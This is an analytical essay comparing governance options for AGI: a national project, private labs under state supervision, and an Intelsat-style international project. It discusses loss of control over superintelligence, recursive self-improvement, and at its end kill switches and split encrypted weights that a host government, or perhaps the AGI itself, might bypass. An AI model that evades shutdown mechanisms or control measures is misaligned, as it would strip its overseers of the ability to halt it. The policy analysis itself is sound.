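One commenter proposed giving pre-training to a single national project and leaving most of the remaining work to private firms, aiming to keep the benefits of a single project while avoiding most of the concentration of power. Pre-training is the huge, expensive computation that teaches a model general knowledge and skills from vast amounts of data. In post-training, developers then shape the model to follow instructions, reason well or do particular jobs.

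The "Pre-Training Project" would train the base model and test it for catastrophic risks. Its only other work would be the post-training those two jobs required, including building AI agents to help with its own research. More than five companies would then adapt the model, build products on it, check that each use was safe, and compete to sell access. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices, use its profits to lobby politicians, or steer the technology's uses to its own benefit. No other Western developer could increase the compute used in pre-training, so there would be no domestic race at that stage. Davidson and Hadshar mention a version of the idea in their conclusion as one way to minimize a central project's power.

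The design is attractive because it separates making the most capable model from deciding what everyone can do with it. But the project would still have the strongest model first, with AI research agents running inside, so a ban on outside activities would depend on closely monitoring the people best placed to evade it. The commenter accepts that more work is needed on whether the limits would hold.

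The other weakness has grown since 2024 because labs now get much of their models' improvement from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. A cap on pre-training would leave the private firms free to race on post-training. Extending the project's monopoly to large post-training runs would close that gap, but it would also leave the firms much less to compete over and give the project back much of the power that the design was meant to remove.

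### Markets, secrecy and public trust

Adam Thierer opposes government ownership in any form, not only a single national project. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he defines "hard" nationalization as outright ownership and "soft" nationalization as equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. The soft category includes Senator Bernie Sanders's call for the public to own half of the large AI companies, and the talks that Trump administration officials reportedly held with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

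Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which firms, designs and uses of AI will turn out best, and that markets reveal this by letting many people try, fail and replace each other. Officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop without that evidence. He sees the same mistake in proposals from progressives, populists, national security hawks and the AI companies themselves. Where AI causes problems, he prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

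The argument is strong against a project that picks a single research direction, much like the one the critic of fusion funding feared. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner's case, because a market doesn't reward a lab for preventing harm that falls mostly on other people, such as the theft of model weights by a hostile state. General rules, such as security standards for labs, could address that harm. But the rules would need to be strict, and officials would need to inspect the labs to enforce them, so Thierer's preferred policy might be closer to direct supervision in practice than his language suggests.

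Chessen and Martell (2025) support a large national AGI program, but they don't want it to be secret, military and centralized. They make this argument in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, is a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, so neither is hostile to the security establishment.

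Their main reason is public trust. People adopt a technology when they understand its risks and believe the benefits are greater, and a secret program gives them no way to judge. Their comparison is nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public confidence partly because people associated it with the bomb. Democracy also depends on spreading power out, and a secretive project would concentrate it in a few hands. They also doubt that AGI will be a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing. They expect it to be a general-purpose technology, so the country that applies it most widely will gain more than the country that invents it first.

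The nuclear comparison is only suggestive, since accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also turned people against reactors. The argument about widespread use is stronger, and it conflicts with isolating the model weights and researchers.

They instead propose a program modeled on Apollo that would be public, civilian-led and useful to both civilian and military buyers. It would pay for education, safety research, energy, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. They estimate that Manhattan and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of national income a year, or $100 billion today. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about three times that on infrastructure in 2025. An Apollo-sized program would therefore probably operate alongside the private labs without replacing them. The essay doesn't settle who would control an AGI if one of those labs built it first.

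### Aguirre's refusal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, doesn't want anyone to build AGI, whether in one project or several. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He objects to the combination because it would let AI replace people wholesale, but he accepts powerful AI that lacks one of the three, which he calls Tool AI.

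Aguirre expects AGI to absorb huge parts of economic and social life into systems run by a few giant companies, which may "either be taken over by, or effectively take over, governments". The two outcomes are about equally bad for someone worried about concentrated power, and a project run jointly by company leaders and officials would start out merged. In a note, he responds to the objection that his own plan to limit the computing power available for AI looks like nationalizing computation. He argues that his plan would be far safer than nationalizing the most powerful AI software through a merger of major AI companies and governments, which he says some people have begun to advocate.

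The distinction makes sense, because an official who rations chips can stop other people from building a dangerous system, while an official inside a merged project has the system. But whoever rations chips could also deny them to every developer except a favored one, the same danger Barnett and Scher conceded in their own plan.

Aguirre makes the more radical claim that superintelligence would take power from whoever built it. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern couldn't follow what was going on. He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from control theory. By his summary, a control system needs as many knobs as the thing it controls has ways of varying.

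The claim that control is impossible seems too strong. A driver controls a car without adjusting each piston, because only speed and direction matter to the driver. People might likewise need to control only a few features of an AI's behavior, such as whether it obeys the law or accepts being shut down. It's a hard, open question whether they could do that with something much smarter than they are, and Ashby's law doesn't settle it. Aguirre says the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact" but concedes in a note that the results behind it aren't as thorough as ordinary mathematics.

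His argument about the race itself doesn't need that claim. Once rivals are racing, he says, there are four ways it can end:

1. Agreement or outside force stops it.
2. One side wins and stops the others.
3. The racers destroy each other's ability to continue.
4. Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

A national project aims at the second ending. The winner would have to stop its rivals from building AGI, because otherwise they would soon have it too. Those rivals, who may have nuclear weapons, can foresee this, so each would have strong reasons to steal or destroy the leader's project before it finished. An attempt at the second ending therefore tends to produce the third. The fourth would leave hostile states with extremely powerful systems built in a hurry. Aguirre concludes that only the first is worth aiming for. He allows that AGI could go well if many parties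 governed it jointly and built it with great care, but he thinks no institution capable of this exists.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the premises supporters of a race already accept make racing a terrible idea, and it doesn't try to prove that superintelligence is possible, near or uncontrollable.

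The argument has two premises. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. Otherwise, coming second would be tolerable. The second is that governments are rational, aware of this advantage and mainly concerned with their own survival. Otherwise, no rival would be rushing to build it.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers or chip plants before the project finished. The US could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it had a good chance of winning. The first contradicts the premises. The second is unlikely, because the data centers and their energy use are so large. The third requires a close race, which leaves no spare months for safety.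 Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because China would keep pace if it could steal the work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

If the premises hold, people are also more likely to lose control of the AI. A lead that overwhelms every other military and every other AI probably requires an abrupt jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. An abrupt jump leaves less time to develop methods of control, and those methods may fail when the system becomes much stronger.

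Their third danger is to liberal democracy. Aschenbrenner and others want America to win because it has a free and plural society with divided powers. But an AI that can defeat foreign armies also gives whoever directs it a decisive advantage over everyone else at home. The controllers might be a company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment. A coup would become far easier, and the survival of democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. By winning the race, the US might therefore lose the system of government it was trying to protect.

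Katzke and Futerman think it might be possible to design an AI that answered to democratic institutions. It would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out how to do this would take public debate and research in law, philosophy and institutional design as well as computer science. A race would allow little of either, because the project would have to work quickly and secretly. They suspect that no design would be enough, in which case the best available outcome would be an enlightened despot.

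A superintelligent AI could help a president read everyone's messages, run an agency or police a city, which nuclear missiles can't do. The step from power abroad to power at home is therefore much shorter with superintelligence, though it isn't automatic. This weakens one possible reply to the case against a single project, that the United States has had weapons capable of destroying any country since the Cold War and has remained a democracy. Laws and divided custody could still make the step harder, and a later dispute over design is about how much harder.

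Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument applies only to people who accept its premises. Chessen and Martell reject the idea of a wonder weapon, so they can support a national program without contradiction, and they have less reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner accepts both premises, so the argument is very strong against him.

### If a rival builds it anyway

Aschenbrenner would probably reply that holding back would be worse, because if China built superintelligence while America waited, China would either rule Americans or kill them by mistake. Compared with that, a possible loss of democracy at home looks like the smaller risk.

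Katzke and Futerman illustrate this reasoning with an example. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the US stops, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad. A state that cares only about survival will build. If inspections could bring the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent, the same state would stop.

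They think the situation is a trust dilemma, and that people mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises to hold back are worthless. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears the other will. In their illustrative payoffs, both sides get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Their table, read in the usual order, reverses the payoffs for when only one side races, but this is presumably a mistake, because it would make holding back the best choice in every case.

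With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. That supports their claim that inspections needn't be perfect, but the threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If the payoff for being left behind is minus 20 instead of 0, which seems closer to their own assumption that lying at an adversary's mercy is a worst case, the required confidence rises to about 72 percent. States would still have an incentive to cooperate, but the claim that weak verification would be enough becomes much less convincing.

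Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when a pause would serve a state's interests. Aguirre is a co-author, so this isn't an independent test of his views, but the assumptions are explicit. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for everyone. Winning without a catastrophe counts as 1, and losing without one to a rival that takes everything counts as 0.

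If the two states are equally matched and fairly sure which efforts would succeed, the model gives two thresholds. When catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if the other does, so they need to trust each other. Above 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival keeps racing. Someone who takes human extinction seriously might easily put the ratio above 8.9, but governments may not, and the model uses the governments' own values.

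America's lead may not be enough to make a pause work. A leader that fears catastrophe may find it rational to stop, while the state behind sees a chance to catch up and races. Roussel and colleagues think room for a pause is limited at present but may be growing, because experts, the public and governments have become more worried. Part of their evidence is Biden's order on AI safety, which has since been rescinded, so the trend among governments is less steady than they suggest.

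Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on the subject, for the view that the story of a Chinese race comes almost entirely from American sources. Some of those sources are technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation.

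The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, disagrees. Roussel and colleagues report that it pointed to Alibaba's chief executive, who has announced a plan to develop superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. The plan is good evidence of Alibaba's ambitions but weaker evidence of the Chinese state's. Still, if private Chinese firms can develop superintelligence without a national project, the absence of one is less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is, and a public American Manhattan Project would be about the most conspicuous way to make that claim.

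Rendall and colleagues also object to Aschenbrenner's expectation that the US would use its lead to negotiate safety rules from a position of strength. This would require that China not go to war first and that Washington still want the rules when the time came. They doubt the second condition would hold under the Trump administration. They also agree with Katzke and Futerman, whom they cite, that an American monopoly could produce dictators inside America.

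Stopping everyone depends on detecting cheating. That looks feasible at present, because training a frontier model takes huge data centers that are visible to satellites and chips that few companies can make. Katzke and Futerman also point to whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips. But they concede that detection would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A pause would therefore delay superintelligence, perhaps for a long time, and opponents of a national project would have to explain what the delay was for.

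Rendall and colleagues suggest one use that doesn't depend on trust. The US could work out how to keep advanced AI under control and give the methods away, as it shared technology with the Soviet Union to help prevent unauthorized nuclear launches. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But this would do little about concentrated power and might make it worse, because a would-be dictator also needs an AI that reliably does what its operators want.

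## The case for private labs under growing government authority

Some people predict that Washington will leave the labs private while gradually gaining more power over them. Others, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, want Congress to write this arrangement into law.

### Why a merger looks unlikely

Convergence Analysis, the research group where Katzke works, made the forecast in 2024, partly in response to Aschenbrenner. Its researchers called the process soft nationalization and expected officials to gradually add forms of control as their security worries grew, considering a full takeover only as a last resort.

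They gave three reasons for doubting a merger. First, American policymakers tend to credit competition for the country's lead in AI, and since the 1980s they have mostly moved industries toward private ownership. Second, a merger would be hard to carry out. Several leading AI teams are part of companies such as Google and Meta, which were each already worth over $1 trillion, and removing a lab from its parent would disrupt the whole business. Third, the government could probably get what it wants without owning the labs.

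One reader objected that the first two reasons treat AI as a normal technology, and that officials who became frightened enough of superintelligence would find a way around the legal and economic difficulties. That seems right, so the forecast rests mostly on the third reason. The researchers replied that the government cares about only some uses of AI, such as hacking, weapons and whatever China might obtain, and could control those while leaving the rest of the business alone. They also guessed that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers, and would try milder measures in the meantime.

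### Three levers

The researchers listed thirteen groups of policy levers, each running from mild to severe. The compute group, for example, ranges from reporting requirements to government ownership of the main data centers. They didn't work out the legal basis for each lever, which strongly affects which ones officials are likely to use.

Placing resident inspectors in labs is one of the milder ways for the government to increase its authority over them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants under powers that go back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. No federal law provides for inspectors at AI labs, and until Congress passes one, a lab could ask an inspector to leave. With inspectors in place, a lab would lose control over what officials hear about its work, but it would keep its model weights and customers and still make its own decisions about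 training.

Control over who a lab can sell to is more severe, and the Commerce Department already has much of the power it would need. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. A lab under such a rule could lose foreign customers. It might also have to keep some of its researchers off the work, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee who isn't a permanent resident counts as an export. Congress exempted these controls from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review, so a lab that disagreed would have little recourse.

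A golden share lets its holder veto certain company decisions, however small the holder's stake. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025, when the Japanese firm Nippon Steel bought the company and needed approval under the foreign-investment provisions of the Defense Production Act. Those provisions apply only when a foreign investor is involved, so the government could get a golden share in any other lab only if the lab agreed, perhaps in return for money, chips or permits. The government could then veto the decisions the share covered, which might include releasing a model's weights or selling the company.

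Only the mildest of these three levers requires a new law, so a president in a hurry has a reason to begin with a harsher one.

### The staged path and what has happened on it

In The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of mid-2026 in a journal of the American University in Cairo, the growth of government control has an order:

1. Visibility: labs report large training runs and safety incidents, disclose big computing clusters, and let officials evaluate their models.
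2. Conditional permission: officials gain a say over risky releases, over who may use a model, and over whether its weights may leave the lab.
3. Operational integration: labs do classified development and depend on defense contracts, while the government directs some of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.
4. Ownership: officials consider a takeover only if the earlier stages fail or a crisis strikes.

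The essay predicts that the US AI industry will end up resembling the defense industry, in which firms are privately owned but the government has priority in an emergency.

The federal government first entered the visibility stage with Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and on very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office.

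Voluntary arrangements have filled some of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, although the department soon took down the page announcing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary channel for labs to give the government access to a model 30 days before release. The closest thing to compulsory reporting is a California law, in force since January, that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

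Parts of the later stages have arrived anyway. The government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which belongs in the second stage, and the National Security Agency has reportedly used another Anthropic model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, which belongs in the third. So the stages are useful for sorting government powers but a poor guide to the order in which they arrive. Officials who can restrict a model but have no right to information about it have to rely on tips. Amazon's cloud division reportedly supplied the tip about Fable 5, and the essay's author thinks cloud companies may become a kind of regulator.

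The essay names four triggers that could move Washington to the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if the lab admits that a general release would be unsafe.
- Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in capability, or can't evaluate it independently.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access and the right to override the lab.
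- China makes a breakthrough, or some other geopolitical shock appears to threaten the American lead.

The first trigger has arguably happened already. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public in the spring because of the model's hacking ability. In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Congress still hadn't passed any new law by then. Perhaps the government won't do much about a dangerous capability until somebody uses it to do visible harm.

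The second trigger looks more likely to matter now. Officials may not learn much from a pre-release testing channel about a model that its developer never plans to release.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants Congress to supply the missing law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation on November 30 that would leave the labs private and competing, but under much closer supervision:

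- A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would also test the model.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each lab, with roughly the access of an employee, to check whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
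- The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- A lab would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. An agency could make the wait much longer.

The waiting period is the most unusual part. Labs have used AI for years to write routine code, and Amodei does not object to that. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor and no human understands the process. A waiting period is a fairly simple way to separate the two, because it gives people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

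The wait wouldn't delay AI progress much. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. The delay is presumably so short because a lab can keep doing research with its older models while it waits. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait voluntarily. If kept up, that would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

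Lifland supports most of the proposal but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Judging by these estimates, his plan would do more to let outsiders see and stop what the labs are doing than to slow the labs down.

### Sacks's reply

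David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that the requirements are fixed costs, which a big lab with a single family of models can absorb. He says they don't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Sacks had made a related complaint in October about a bill Anthropic had drafted. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he objected to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

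The strength of the charge depends on who the rules would cover. According to Quartz (2026), the framework Anthropic published in June used the same computing threshold, but it covered only companies that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Very few startups would meet either condition. Sacks has a better point about the word "eventually", because computing gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Congress could address this by letting an agency raise the threshold.

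Two other parts of Amodei's proposal count against the charge of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and as saying that obeying the federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want federal law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits.

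Rules that apply only to the largest companies can still favor one of them, which is a subtler form of capture. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would probably burden it less than a rival starting from nothing.

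Sacks's alternative is for the labs to slow down on their own. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told him to go ahead, since "you guys are the frontier" (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). But Aschenbrenner's problem still applies, because commercial rivals can't risk pausing, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds all of them.

### A funded version

Labs could also stay private while the government pays to speed up their work. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a program modeled on the one that helped companies produce Covid vaccines within a year. The government would define the goal, an AI system that can do ten years of AI research in one, and set the tests. It would also fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and startups, coordinate computing power, and protect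 the labs from spies.

Laye draws on a forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five policy experts, who doubted that the government could directly manage AI development as it had managed Cold War projects. He says the exercise "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project wasn't feasible, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from the judgment of 11 people.

The vaccine program also had an advantage that Laye's version would lack. The Food and Drug Administration could refuse to authorize a vaccine no matter how much the government had spent on it. No federal agency has a comparable, clearly established power over AI models, so the officials who paid for a system might also decide whether it was safe.

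### Authority without law

The best argument for keeping the labs private is that the people who judge a model don't own it. A regulator can block a release without admitting that its own project failed, which the director of a national project couldn't easily do. Some forms of government authority would weaken this separation. If the government owned shares in a lab, as Trump suggested in June that it might, blocking a model would cost the government money. If the military depended on a model, the regulator would have to overrule military leaders to block it.

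The separation also requires a regulator with legal powers, and so far Washington has relied mostly on agreements. The accord that company heads signed at the White House in September is one page long. Basu reports that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that making AI safe was the companies' responsibility. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) writes that members of the newly elected Congress seem keener on regulation, but their bills would have to survive a presidential veto.

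In the meantime, someone still has to decide which models are released. In The Cairo Review's account of the Fable 5 dispute, White House officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and labs appear to have improvised a process. The essay predicts that soft nationalization will advance more through such crises than through legislation.

One early reader of the Convergence Analysis work wondered whether the government could gain as much control over a lab through informal, mostly unannounced means as it would through nationalization. It probably could get quite far. A lab that needs chips, permits, contracts and permission to release its next model has good reasons to agree to a private request. It can't appeal a request made by phone, and its competitors can't tell whether they got the same terms. The lack of rules could also benefit an executive whom the White House likes. If a few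 executives and officials settled the important questions this way, they would have something close to a joint AGI project, without a founding agreement that anyone could read or enforce.

Amodei says that decisions to block a model should follow a well-defined process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing AI risks is so immature, but he would still rather the government made them than the companies. A law would help only if it made officials give reasons and let a court review them, which export control law mostly doesn't do. Even then the courts might be too slow, because a lawsuit over a frontier model could easily last longer than the model stays at the frontier. Amodei complained in June that policy moves very slowly compared with AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous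 AI*, 2026).

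## The case for sharing control among countries

About 96 percent of people live outside the United States. They would have no vote in how a private American lab or an American national project used AGI, but they would have to live with the decisions. Supporters of an international project think sharing control would protect Americans too. Partner countries that fear domination have a strong reason to insist on checks, and checks that stop a president from using AGI against Canada or Japan might also make it harder to use against voters at home.

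A shared project need not include every country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a public-private partnership. Countries without certified domestic regulation could not import advanced chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" build frontier models together to protect their sovereignty. But it estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, so all other countries combined would start with about 10 percent.

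### Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), puts the United States at the center and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, and Forethought doesn't plan to continue the work for now, but the design is detailed enough to show who would control what.

The project would have nine founders. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, and companies worth more than $1 trillion, could buy in later. China would be encouraged to join but wouldn't be a founder, on the assumption that the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan wouldn't be a founder either, to make China more likely to join.

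The project would hire one or more labs to build the AI and would own the resulting models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the labs would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the project approved and could verify that the model wouldn't do much to automate AI research.

Votes would follow equity:

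- The United States would have 52 percent.
- The other eight founders would share 15 percent.
- Countries "in good standing", which means that they don't train frontier models without permission or attack members, would share 10 percent. Half of that would go equally to each country and half by population.
- Later buyers could have the remaining 23 percent, which the project would sell in stages to pay for successive training runs.

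Every country with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board of governors. Companies could own equity and collect profits but couldn't vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make or block them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block one. Major decisions include deployment, any release of the model weights, and the model spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave and whose instructions it follows.

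The draft treaty is weaker than the proposal it is supposed to carry out. It adds some matters to the list of major decisions, such as which lab gets the contract, but omits the requirement that two thirds of the founders agree. Major decisions would depend only on votes, and equity held by companies has none. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make every major decision alone. Adding one sentence to the treaty would fix this.

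The treaty makes "when to deploy a model" a major decision, but it isn't clear whether using a model inside the project to help build the next one counts as deploying it. If it doesn't, the Americans could decide most of what happens during an intelligence explosion by simple majority. That would be close to the intended arrangement. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says the plan gives other countries influence over a small number of decisions and lets the United States "call the shots day to day", which Forethought thinks makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic.

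The partners would also have physical protection. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and distribute the parts among these countries, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the countries agreed.

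### How Intelsat shared its votes

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, and told it to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and coverage was global by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

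Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, which would shrink every founder's share in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 percent. (These figures don't quite fit together, because cutting 60.1 percent by 17 percent of itself leaves just under 50. A starting share of 61 percent would fit.) No decision could pass without the United States.

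Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a budget but not block it. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

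The interim agreement also committed the members to negotiate a permanent one. The United States expected this to reduce its influence, but it kept its word. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. This is probably the best evidence that a dominant country will honor an agreement to share control.

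But the United States had got most of what it wanted by then. It had wanted an early victory over the Soviet Union in space and a network that reached poor countries, which AT&T probably wouldn't have built. The military had separate satellites for its secrets, so the Americans never had to share the satellites their security depended on. Forethought's draft treaty copies the interim arrangement and requires a permanent one within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its lead in AI grows.

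### The Quebec Agreement

The atomic bomb is a harder test of the case for sharing control. Aschenbrenner, who wants a coalition of democracies to develop superintelligence, suggested the wartime pact on the bomb between Britain and the United States as a possible model.

Britain was ahead in 1941, when its scientists concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible. Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn, and the British responded coolly because they didn't think they needed it. Within about a year the American program was far larger, and the Americans began to restrict what they told the British. Churchill then had to ask for a partnership.

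Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943. Britain and the United States agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with others unless both consented. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the cooperation.

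On paper, Britain could veto the use of the atomic bomb. This right mattered formally at least once, on July 4, 1945, when the British representative told the committee that his government agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. There had been little debate in London. The bombs, factories and aircraft were all American, so a British refusal would have worked only if Washington chose to respect it.

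The agreement was secret, even from Congress. In 1944 the two leaders signed a second secret paper promising full cooperation after the war, but Roosevelt died in April 1945 and American officials couldn't find their copy. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. When leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a say over American bombs, they were appalled and wanted to end it. Britain needed American money and nuclear information, so in January 1948 it gave up its right of consent and a large share of the uranium supply in exchange for limited technical cooperation.

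Britain's veto over American use of the bomb lasted less than four and a half years and ended only two and a half years after the first bomb exploded. Forethought's interim arrangement might need to last twice that long after the first AGI is built. The United States never openly broke its promise about using the bomb, but it didn't have to, because Britain came to depend on the United States so heavily that it gave up the veto.

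Still, an AGI treaty could avoid some of Britain's mistakes. Two leaders made the Quebec Agreement privately, without any legislature's approval. Britain had no bombs and no way to disable American ones. A public treaty ratified by the Senate would be harder to forget, and partners who controlled part of the hardware would have bargaining power instead of relying only on American goodwill.

### Can partners restrain the host?

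A host country that has the engineers, the largest data centers and the army could take over the project as soon as it no longer needed its partners. Voting rules wouldn't stop it, because a government willing to seize an AGI would be willing to ignore a vote.

Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are meant to stop this. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote one of the best-known early books on superintelligence, has described a way to build such a switch. Each partner country would have a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the data centers at regular intervals. The data centers would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centers needed messages from four of them, no country could halt the project alone, but any six could halt it by withholding their messages.

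These locks would probably delay a determined host rather than stop it. Splitting the encrypted weights protects the stored copies, but a data center normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and engineers with access to the machines might copy them then. Special chips could make copying much harder. But a government that controlled the building could also try to bypass the switch, with help from some of the best engineers in the world or perhaps the AGI itself. The delay could still be useful if it gave the partners time to shut down the half of the computing power on their own territory.

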